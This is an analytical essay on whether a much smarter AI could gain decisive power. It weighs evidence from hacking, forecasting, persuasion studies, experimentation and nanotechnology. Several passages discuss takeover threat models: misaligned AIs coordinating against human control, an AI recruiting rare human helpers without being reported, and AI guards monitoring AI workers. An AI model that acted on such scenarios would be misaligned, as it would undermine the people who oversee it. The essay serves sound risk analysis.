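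Her answer counts against the claim that all people are nearly identical in ability. But much of the spread in chess comes from practice, and two people with the same IQ can be 1,000 rating points apart. Her answer also doesn't show how much skill beyond the human range is worth, and the Leela results suggest that it can be worth several pawns. Comparisons between people also don't measure an AI's advantages in speed and numbers.

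I think these studies are good evidence against the most casual version of the strong view, that a somewhat cleverer agent soon ends up in charge, but weak evidence about a very large cognitive advantage. Both critics and supporters of the strong view still have to explain why the relationship between cognitive advantage and power would stay shallow or suddenly become steep.

### Computer networks

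Computer security is a better test of AI itself, because attackers face few physical limits and can run a thousand copies of a program that can break into a computer. Wealth also protects the defender less than it would in a war, since a bank can spend far more than its attacker and still be broken into because it missed one flaw.

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a long attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. With only ten attempts, a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% would fit the result. The simulated network also had no human defenders, so the result is better evidence of AI's ability to carry out a long plan than of its ability to beat an opponent. Also in 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real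 organisations.

This supports the premise that a more capable AI can chain many actions together, in a field where the number of steps used to be a serious obstacle. When an attack takes many steps, small improvements at each one can matter a great deal. Suppose a network has five independent layers of defence, and an attacker gets past each one 20% of the time (these numbers are invented). The whole attack works about once in 3,000 tries. If better AI raises the figure for each layer to 70%, it works about once in six. A defender who uses AI to bring each layer back down to 20% undoes all of the attacker's progress.

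An attacker can get into a network without gaining control of what it's connected to. The owner can disconnect machines, restore them from backups and cancel stolen passwords if she notices the intrusion in time. An attacker who steals money has to move it past banks that can freeze accounts. Hacking is therefore strong evidence that intelligence can bring access quickly, but weaker evidence that it can bring lasting power.

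### When the defenders have AI too

Leela's human opponents had to play without a computer. If they had been allowed one, they would have won nearly every game because of their extra rook. Similarly, a government or company facing a hostile AI could use AI of its own while keeping its advantage in money, staff and legal authority.

In a conversation with Cotra, Narayanan made a version of this point about business. He isn't convinced that an ability to run a successful company can exist in the abstract, because success means having an edge over everyone else trying to do the same. If one copy of an AI is good at it, competitors can use another copy. The same reasoning applies to hacking. An attacker may be able to probe a system automatically at a million points, but a defender can scan those same points automatically and put further barriers behind them.

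Cotra agreed that such abilities are relative, but she thought people could still lose out. Once every company takes advice from AI, a firm run by humans alone can't compete. The next step might be a world in which human chief executives keep the title but must let AI make every decision, because all their rivals do. Narayanan replied that we are definitely headed for that world, though over decades. He compared it to the internet, which no company can now do without, and wasn't sure that it posed a safety risk.

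The comparison with the internet seems wrong in one respect, because AI, unlike the internet, might have goals that conflict with the strategy of a company that depends on it. Narayanan's argument is a good reason to doubt that one company, or one AI, will pull far ahead of rivals with similar systems. But it doesn't show that the humans in those companies will stay in charge, because that depends on the gap between people and AI.

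Cotra also worries that defensive AI might not stay on the defenders' side. She said that if AI systems are misaligned in similar ways and collectively very powerful, they might coordinate to undermine human control. In that case, the AI systems a government bought to guard its AI workers would be potential opponents too.

The conquistadors succeeded despite fighting one another. Cortés had to fight Spanish soldiers sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war before they had finished conquering Peru. Kokotajlo infers that AI systems could take over even while competing fiercely with one another. But the Spanish could easily recognise one another, and they shared a language, a religion and a king. AI systems from rival companies might have nothing comparable in common. To conspire, they would have to discover that their goals were compatible and make credible promises to one another,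 all through channels that people might be watching. An AI guarding the others could also be rewarded for reporting the plot.

Having one AI system guard another while it works is more reassuring when the two systems differ. If the guard and the worker are copies of the same model, they probably have the same faults, and each can predict fairly well what the other would do. A company that wants its AI systems to check one another therefore has a reason to buy them from different developers, even if one developer's model is the best at both jobs.

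## How well a smarter system could predict events and persuade people

To carry out a plan that takes years and depends on other people, a planner has to predict how rivals, officials and voters will behave, and get some of them to behave differently. On the strong view, a much smarter planner would be much better at both, but on the bottleneck view it would gain little, because people are already close to the limits of what is possible. Researchers can test this part of the dispute more directly than most, because they can score forecasts against events and measure how much a conversation changes someone's opinion.

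### Errors that double

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles at every step, and that the forecast is useless once it is off by a metre. If we measure the starting position to within a millimetre, the error after *n* steps is 2^*n* millimetres, so the forecast lasts about ten steps (2^10 is 1,024). Now suppose an engineer builds an instrument a thousand times as precise. The forecast then lasts about twenty steps, and another thousandfold improvement adds only ten more. In general,

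steps of useful forecast = log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error).

A forecast 100 steps ahead would require measuring the starting position with an error far smaller than the width of an atomic nucleus. Better reasoning doesn't remove this requirement, because even a forecaster who knew the laws of motion perfectly would need to know the starting position that precisely.

It is less clear how much of human affairs behaves this way. People may be even harder to predict than the weather, because governments react to one another's moves, while the weather doesn't react to how people prepare for it. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* therefore expects political forecasts to stay less accurate than weather forecasts. A reply to readers on Astral Codex Ten, apparently by Scott Alexander, accepts that there is some barrier to prediction. But forecasters can predict the weather six days ahead,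 and can say something about the climate six months ahead, such as whether to expect a big El Niño. The reply says nobody knows whether the barrier is close to the abilities of the best current forecasters or very far beyond them.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary forecasters, at least, are far from the limit that chaos sets on prediction. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days. In the doubling example, the same fivefold increase, from ten steps to fifty, would take about a trillion times the precision (2^40), and nobody thinks superforecasters know the state of the world a trillion times better. Regular forecasters were therefore probably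 losing most of their accuracy to something other than chaos, such as weighing the evidence badly. This comparison doesn't show whether the same is true of superforecasters.

A planner can also correct course along the way instead of forecasting the whole route. A driver can't predict every gust of wind on a hundred-mile trip, but she stays in her lane by looking and steering. In the doubling example, someone who measures again and corrects the position every five steps keeps the error within 32 times its starting size, however long the journey.

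Another option is to choose plans that don't depend on the unpredictable part. A casino makes money without knowing where the roulette ball will land. Someone who expects a power struggle but can't predict the winner can lend money to every side.

These are good replies, but correcting course works only if mistakes are recoverable, and in a secret plan many aren't. Plans that work in almost any future also tend to be fairly obvious. Everyone knows that money and friends help, so a planner who relies on such plans gains less from being cleverer than one who could foresee the whole struggle. The people the system is working against can also watch what happens and adjust their plans.

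### Whether intelligence helps less as plans get longer

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman apply the point about chaos to the question of who would end up in charge. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, but argue that its advantage shrinks as plans get longer. A sophisticated forecasting method beats a simple one by a wide margin at short range, but further ahead both get worse until neither does better than a rule of thumb. In weather forecasting, for example, heavy computation is most useful for periods of days to weeks.

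They imagine a contest between two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is entirely AI. Both firms can use AI for work that somebody can evaluate when it is finished, such as a program or a bridge design. The all-AI firm's only extra advantage is in long-range strategy, where they think additional cleverness helps least. If they are right, people could hold their own against a scheming AI by using AI systems with only short-term goals.

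They also cite the Swedish army's cognitive tests, on which doctors score higher than the heads of large companies or members of parliament, although the last two jobs involve longer-range decisions. But medical schools select students by academic results and voters don't select politicians that way, so the scores may reflect how people get these jobs more than what the jobs require.

One reader objected that an AI has to find only one long plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every long plan fails. But the AI would also have to recognise the working plan in advance, which chaos makes difficult. Another reader pointed out that scientists pursue long programmes too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof.

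Barak and Edelman also argued that an AI will learn little from training on a long task if it gets a reward only at the end and each step might lead to a dead end, because it will rarely reach the reward. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each step, it would finish a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time.

AI has since become much better at long tasks. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the most its tasks can measure. That is a more than 200-fold increase in about three years, even allowing for a correction that lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

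This is strong evidence against the argument about training, since developers have evidently found ways to teach AI to complete long tasks. It is much weaker evidence against the main argument. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and by Barak and Edelman's definition, writing a program to a specification is a short-term goal even if it takes weeks, because somebody can test the program on delivery. Their examples of long-term goals include maximising a company's value over the next decade. They also claim that AI's lead over people shrinks as the horizon grows, which METR doesn't measure. A real version of their contest between two firms would be a much better test, though it might take ten years.

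### Forecasting elections and wars

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more testable prediction, that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. Their reason is that human performance is already close to the irreducible error.

A common measure of forecasting error, the Brier score, makes this idea exact. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, her score is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance, given all the information available, is *q*, her average score is

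*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

No forecaster can remove the first term. If *q* is 70%, that term is 0.21, and a forecast of 60% adds only 0.01, so even a perfect forecaster would improve on her score by less than 5%. In effect, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the second term is already small for trained people. But *q* depends on the information available, so a system that read ten thousand local newspapers, or broke into a ministry's email, could reduce the first term as well.

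The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. These are the bots' scores in each season, where zero means a tie and a negative number means the professionals won:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
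| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), and four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. But in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to people and machines, and other AIs came second and fifth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning, and warns that such tournaments involve a lot of luck.

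The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he concluded that they were close, though by then he was working with an AI forecasting company.

A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, a continually updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. The institute later reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably done so by July. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment disputes the result in *Not So Fast*, saying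 that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its work for clients. Good Judgment sells human superforecasting and admits that its sample is small.

Some of the AI systems' apparent foresight comes from prediction-market traders. For half of ForecastBench's questions, all the forecasters, including the superforecasters, see a market price that reflects what traders think. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the data, finds that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than they would have by submitting that price. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons, though the top AI system and the superforecasters came closest. Without the price, ForecastBench's own basic models scored little better than someone who always answers 50%.

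A few AI forecasters have made money against those traders. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is one success picked from many attempts, but it is too large to dismiss easily as luck. Alexander asked the developer whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, to more than $100 billion. The developer said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar systems were competing for the rest. Better foresight made him wealthy, but only while enough people were willing to bet against it.

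The most important weakness for a planner may be in conditional forecasts. A planner needs to know how an election result would change if it leaked a document or paid for a campaign, as well as who is likely to win. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts thought it had since improved but was still behind the top superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause. High umbrella sales predict rain, for example, but buying umbrellas doesn't make rain more likely.

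Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because a tie isn't meaningful outperformance. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. It is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified, but we would also see a tie for a while if AI were on its way to surpassing us. If bots stayed level with the professionals through 2027 while AI kept improving at other things, that would start to suggest a ceiling near the human level.

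### How much room is left above the best forecasters

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* he tries to estimate by how much. He uses a scale based on Metaculus results, on which always guessing 50% scores −20, an average person scores 0, the best AI forecaster about 30, a professional about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. He then makes three guesses about the ceiling, each assuming that the best possible AI would improve on the best people by as much as some past advance improved on what came before it.

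| Past advance | Implied ceiling | Average forecast for an event that happens, when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| From simple statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From ordinary superforecasters to Samotsvety, a team of the very best | 65 | 56% |
| From the best human chess players to the best programs | 85 | 62% |

The first row relies on a 2010 study of American football games and film revenues, in which prediction markets beat simple models by only 3–6%. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, takes this as a sign that there isn't much left to predict. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict, using measures such as salary caps, but nobody designs wars and elections that way. For the third row, he takes the handicap that makes a game between a chess grandmaster and a program even, and converts it into a gap between forecasters.

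Alexander acknowledges that these estimates are rough. He guessed some of the scores with quick calculations, relied increasingly on AI to do them, and jokes about the risk that the whole post is a product of "AI psychosis". The estimates also depend on how good Samotsvety is. The second estimate uses a score of 50, based on the team's own generous account, but one of Alexander's reviewers thought 40 was more realistic. By the same reasoning, a score of 40 would lower the second ceiling from 65 to 45 and the third to about 55.

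The percentages in the last column understate the advantage. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are accurate and she moves every 50% market up or down by the same amount. She would sometimes be on the wrong side, so to average 62% on events that happen, she would have to give about 75% to half of the events and 25% to the other half. She would then pick the right side three times out of four, where the market's 50% is no better than chance. At an average of 54%, she would pick the right side about 64% of the time.

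That would be worth a fortune in a market, as long as other people kept betting. It would help less with a long plan that couldn't change course. If a plan, such as one for a coup, depended on predicting ten coin-toss events in a row, an ordinary forecaster would get all ten right about once in a thousand tries. The forecaster who is right 75% of the time would manage it about 6% of the time, so the plan would still probably fail.

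### Contests of persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuasion, but only about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Barak and Edelman doubt that greater intelligence helps much with persuasion in general. They say that being smarter than a dog or a child can be little help in talking the dog out of a bone or the child out of a toy.

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), a preprint that first appeared in June 2026. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with either a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them. They weren't told which it was, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.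 A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
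|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Among people who had opposed the proposal they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

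In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a fundraising firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, they raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

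So the advantage seems to be speed rather than a deeper understanding of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think speed is decisive in few real tasks, but persuasion by text appears to be one of them. The experiment doesn't support the idea that a smarter system could find words nobody could resist, but it doesn't rule it out either, because it tested only current models and told them to use one strategy, which may suit long messages better than short ones.

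### Lasting influence and obedience

A short conversation can change someone's answer on a survey without having much lasting effect. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

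A lasting two-point shift from one chat is still impressive, and it could decide a close election if an AI could talk to most of the voters. The effect might also build up over repeated conversations, but nobody tested that here. However, the participants were paid, and most voters wouldn't agree to a 14-minute political chat with a stranger. The chats were also text-only, so a human persuader couldn't use her voice, her face or an existing friendship. If a campaign flooded people with messages, they might also stop reading them.

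The AI asked participants to reconsider a policy or give away up to £1, which is much less than asking them to hand over a password, disobey an employer or keep a dangerous secret. A guard who likes an AI may still refuse to unlock a door for it, because he would be punished if anyone found out. Many important decisions also need several people's approval, so an AI might have to persuade all of them without any of them warning the others.

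The experiment therefore leaves the literal prediction about persuasion untested. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity voluntarily, and the same objection applies to £1. The objection is fair, but it makes the prediction hard to test, because no ethics committee would let researchers measure how well AI can talk people into ruining themselves. Losses to AI-run scams, compared with losses to human scammers, might be the best evidence available.

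The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor gave persuasion as an example of an area where people are already close to the limit. Yet in the first two experiments, the highest estimate for any individual human persuader was 9.9 points, while the AI's average was 13.9. Narayanan and Kapoor did say it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience, and slow typing might be another. But speed would help an AI trying to influence millions of people, whether or not it counts as intelligence.

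An AI might not need to persuade most people. Suppose that only one person in 10,000 would knowingly help an AI do something illegal (an invented figure). An AI that talked to a million people could find a hundred helpers, which no human recruiter could do alone. It would also have approached 999,900 people who wouldn't help, and any of them could report it. To recruit safely, it would have to predict who was willing before asking for anything suspicious. Forecasts of elections and market prices provide very little evidence about how well it could predict what individuals would do.

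## How far thinking can replace experiments, construction and adoption

An AI that could predict events and persuade people would still have to act in the physical world. Curing a disease or building a power station requires finding out how bodies or materials behave, making things, and getting people to use them. The strong and bottleneck views disagree about how much time better thinking could save on these steps.

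### Getting more from each test

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that minds a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily invent things a thousand times faster, because they would spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

But they think a good reasoner can shorten the wait too. She can look for a quicker test, or use one messy experiment to study several questions and untangle the results afterwards. She can also run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel. If one test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 independent tests is right about 98% of the time. This works only if the errors are independent. If a drug damages the liver but doesn't harm cells in a dish, testing it in 25 dishes will give the same wrong answer 25 times.

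Engineers can sometimes skip an experiment by building something that works whatever the result would have been. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, GPS satellites went up with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that didn't, so the system would have worked either way. This is easy with two possibilities but gets much harder as the number grows.

They also cite the Human Genome Project, which its planners expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, because researchers kept improving their methods and mapped most of the genome in the last two years. This is good evidence that clever people can speed up slow experiments. But the genome they declared finished in 2003 still lacked about 8% of the sequence. Filling most of those gaps took longer than the project itself, until 2022, when machines could read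 much longer stretches of DNA.

Yudkowsky and Soares's boldest claim is that old data may be enough. They say that eight years passed before anyone tested general relativity on new data, by photographing starlight bending around the Sun during the 1919 eclipse, but that careful thinkers could already tell the theory was right because it explained a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit. The eight years seem to run from 1911, when Einstein published an early prediction of how far starlight would bend. That prediction was half the correct size. He corrected it in 1915 by finishing the theory, with no new measurement of starlight, and this correction supports their claim better than their own account does.

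Mercury also shows the danger of relying on old data. Half a century earlier, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had explained the same oddity by proposing an undiscovered planet close to the Sun. It was a sensible guess, because he had correctly predicted Neptune from the odd motion of Uranus. Astronomers searched for the new planet for decades, but it didn't exist. Einstein could also manage with so little data partly because gravity follows simple laws, and nobody expects to find such a simple equation for an organ like the liver.

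### Machines that have to work the first time

People already replace tests with thought when testing is difficult. Programmers can easily rerun a program, so they write versions that don't quite work and fix whatever breaks. Engineers can't bring a probe back from Mars to fix it, so they think much harder before launch. They also give it general-purpose instruments that people on Earth can put to new uses later. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI would behave more like the probe's engineers if experiments were slow for it.

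But those engineers rely on a huge number of earlier tests. They fire engines on test stands, shake the frame and run the electronics in vacuum chambers. Many of the parts have also flown before. A probe needs few trial runs in space because people have done thousands on the ground. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a forum post, makes the same point about electronics. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board and expect it to work the first time because she builds it from chips whose behaviour is extremely predictable, but a new kind of machine would have no such parts.

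The reliability of individual parts can greatly affect whether a machine works the first time. A machine that needs all 200 of its parts to work has an 82% chance of working the first time if each part is 99.9% reliable, but only about a 1 in 29,000 chance if each is 95% reliable.

Even extensive testing may not reveal how a machine will fail in new conditions. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) describes the loss of Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that lost contact in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve and built up for eleven months in zero gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, and its engineers knew the relevant physics, but no test on Earth had reproduced such a long, slow leak in zero gravity.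 Nautilus' *This Mars Probe Went Missing* (2025) instead draws a lesson about cost-cutting, though it adds that Mars missions have often failed.

Remote control doesn't solve the problem either. Viking 1 worked on Mars for six years, partly because engineers could send it new software. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and permanently lost contact.

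Yudkowsky tells these stories to argue that people will probably fail to make superintelligence safe, because tests on weaker AI won't reproduce the conditions that matter. The same reasoning applies to the superintelligence's own plans, since its first factory or its first attempt to run a power grid without people would also be new. He could reply that a mind better than those of NASA's engineers would have asked what a slow leak does over eleven months and sent up a better valve. That is plausible for the valve, since the physics was familiar, but less plausible where nobody has recorded the relevant facts.

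Having only one try doesn't guarantee failure. Yudkowsky's other example is France, which had spent years building fortifications but lost in 1940 when Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest. A commenter on the post pointed out that attackers in a war also get only one try, and that Germany's gamble worked.

Simulation might reduce the need for tests further, but commenters on an article in Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy Lee, disagreed about how far. One commenter, apparently Lee, argued that nobody will ever simulate a rocket launch atom by atom, so engineers have to simplify, and only a real launch can show whether they simplified correctly. The same commenter added that a supplier might send a part that doesn't match its specifications. A reader replied that engineers don't design skyscrapers by trial and error, but use past data to get a new design right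 the first time. The reader asked why good planning couldn't reduce the number of tests to zero if it can reduce it to one.

Skyscrapers are a good example of what thinking can do when steel, concrete and wind are well understood, but they are little evidence about materials nobody has worked with. The reader's better point is that an AI in conflict with people would only have to finish its tests before people worked out what it was doing, not do without them.

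### Building with single atoms

Molecular nanotechnology is the hardest case for both sides, because it would be so unlike anything people have built and so much would follow if it worked. It would use machines about the size of large molecules to put atoms exactly where a design requires them. Eric Drexler worked out the idea in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare ordinary chemistry to making a Lego model by shaking a bag of bricks, and molecular nanotechnology to placing each brick by hand.

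Their best argument is that nature already has something similar. Algae are microscopic solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day, and every living cell contains ribosomes, which assemble proteins from coded instructions. Biology is also far from the physical limits. The forces that fold a protein into shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, and evolution can reach a design only through small steps that each bring some advantage. In 1998 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas sketched an artificial red blood cell. Nobody knows how to make one, but it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume, enough for a person to hold their breath for four hours.

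If machines like this could copy themselves from sunlight and the elements in air, they would need no supply chain, so people couldn't stop them by cutting off one of several key suppliers, as they could with a chip factory. Drexler's calculations, which Yudkowsky and Soares call conservative, allow for copies that double in number every hour. At that rate, a speck weighing a trillionth of a gram would grow to about a billion tonnes after 90 doublings, in less than four days. Algae could do the same in three months if they didn't run out of light and nutrients or get eaten. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a few months' lead with this technology could bring a decisive strategic advantage.

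Some proposals are more modest. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a 2000s project to develop the technology, described a machine that might fit on a desk. It would run on natural gas, propane or acetylene and need electricity and cooling. It would shorten supply chains, but its owner would still depend on the gas and electricity companies.

Critics doubt that anyone can build such machines. The forum post *grey goo is unlikely* quotes the objection that a tool can't simply put a single atom where it is wanted. A fairly large group of other atoms has to hold the atom and guide the reaction, so the tool would have to be "something very much like an enzyme". The chemist Richard Smalley made this argument in a 2003 debate with Drexler. Yudkowsky and Soares think the comparison to enzymes suggests a way to build the machines. Ribosomes could make proteins, and those proteins could make the tools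 for working with stronger materials, much as the body uses proteins to build bone.

The most detailed criticism comes from *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. He examined the Nanofactory Collaboration's publications and found that all were theoretical. One paper simulated the very simple task of carrying a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leaving them there. A tool at that scale can't simply let go, so titotal compares it to a bricklayer who has to glue his hand to the brick, glue the brick to the wall, and then rip his hand away. In the simulation, the carbon usually came away with the tool. The better of two designs failed four times out of five, and the tools also tended to stick to one another. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported success every time, a result titotal finds hard to believe.

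Only one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. It gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond surfaces are so hard to image that the team couldn't have told whether an atom had gone to the right place. It moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration had hoped to sell working nanofactories by 2030, but titotal guesses that at the current rate of research they are at least 60 years away, if they ever come. He also doubts that tools made from proteins would help much. It isn't clear how they would stop the other tools sticking together, or why a wobbly biological arm would place atoms better than a computer-controlled one.

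Moriarty's experience counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's guess that nanotechnology is mostly a cognitive challenge and that the testing wouldn't have to take long. The theorists had spent years designing the tool, and the project stalled because nobody could see the surface. But the project was small, short and poorly funded. Readers also objected that titotal looked mainly at the next decade and assumed no intelligence explosion, while Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence. Simulations that take weeks on a supercomputer would seriously delay a graduate student, but perhaps not a patient AI.

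Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an early superintelligence may not be able to build every machine that is physically possible. They also say that their book's argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology, and the book's takeover story avoids anything so powerful. Some of titotal's readers disagreed about whether this defence is fair. One imagined a passenger who says ten times that the ship's boilers will explode, then says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead after an engineer shows that the boilers are fine. She could still be right, but her listeners should trust her a little less. Another replied that the passenger's real claim was always that the ship would be sabotaged, and that the boilers were only an example.

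The first reader seems right that we should lower our estimate somewhat. To do without people, an AI that lacked nanotechnology would need what Cotra calls a self-sufficient AI population, with ordinary mines, chip plants and repair crews. That would take longer to build and be much easier to notice.

### Mathematics and the laboratory

If the need for experiments holds research back, AI should advance fastest in fields that don't need them, such as mathematics. This is roughly what happened in 2025 and 2026. In July 2025, the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI, was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. Noahpinion reports that AI also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about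 when a set of polynomial equations can be run in reverse.

A mathematician can often check an answer at her desk, and sometimes a computer can check it for her. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Human referees would need years to read all 722 manuscripts, so even in mathematics, checking can become the slow part once ideas are easy to produce.

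Progress in laboratories is harder to assess. In September 2026, Reuters reported an apparent success in biology in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The New York Times then asked *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may still have contributed something valuable, but it started from years of other people's experiments, as AlphaFold did. We learn little from the episode about how fast AI could have made the discovery without that work.

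A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. Among 153 novices, 5.2% of those who could use AI (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet (about five). With so few successes, the trial might well have had the same result even if AI had doubled or halved a beginner's chances.

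The models also dated from mid-2025, and later ones are much better at most things researchers can measure. And the participants were beginners using a chatbot, whereas Amodei describes AI that directs skilled technicians and laboratory robots. Still, almost everyone in the AI group failed despite always having access to a chatbot with an enormous knowledge of biology, which suggests that knowing what to do doesn't replace the manual skill to do it.

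### More code and no more downloads

Software should be an easy case for AI because a program needs no factory, but somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works, release it and find users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured AI's effect at several of these stages. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

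At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 divided by 1.3). Some of the extra work may have gone into making programs better, which a count of releases would miss, and some may have been waiting for a person to review it. Downloads are also limited by how many hours a day people have to use software. But download counts leave out the programs companies write for themselves, where easily written code may be most useful.

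These results also help explain why AI's effects are so hard to find in national statistics. Suppose writing software makes up 3% of the economy (an invented figure) and AI makes it 30% more productive. The whole economy would see a one-time gain of about 0.9%, spread over several years.

Firms are adopting AI steadily rather than explosively. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to a Census question that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), and the economist Alex Tabarrok both draw on. At that rate, reaching half of all firms would take almost five more years, though new technologies often spread faster midway through their adoption than at the start.

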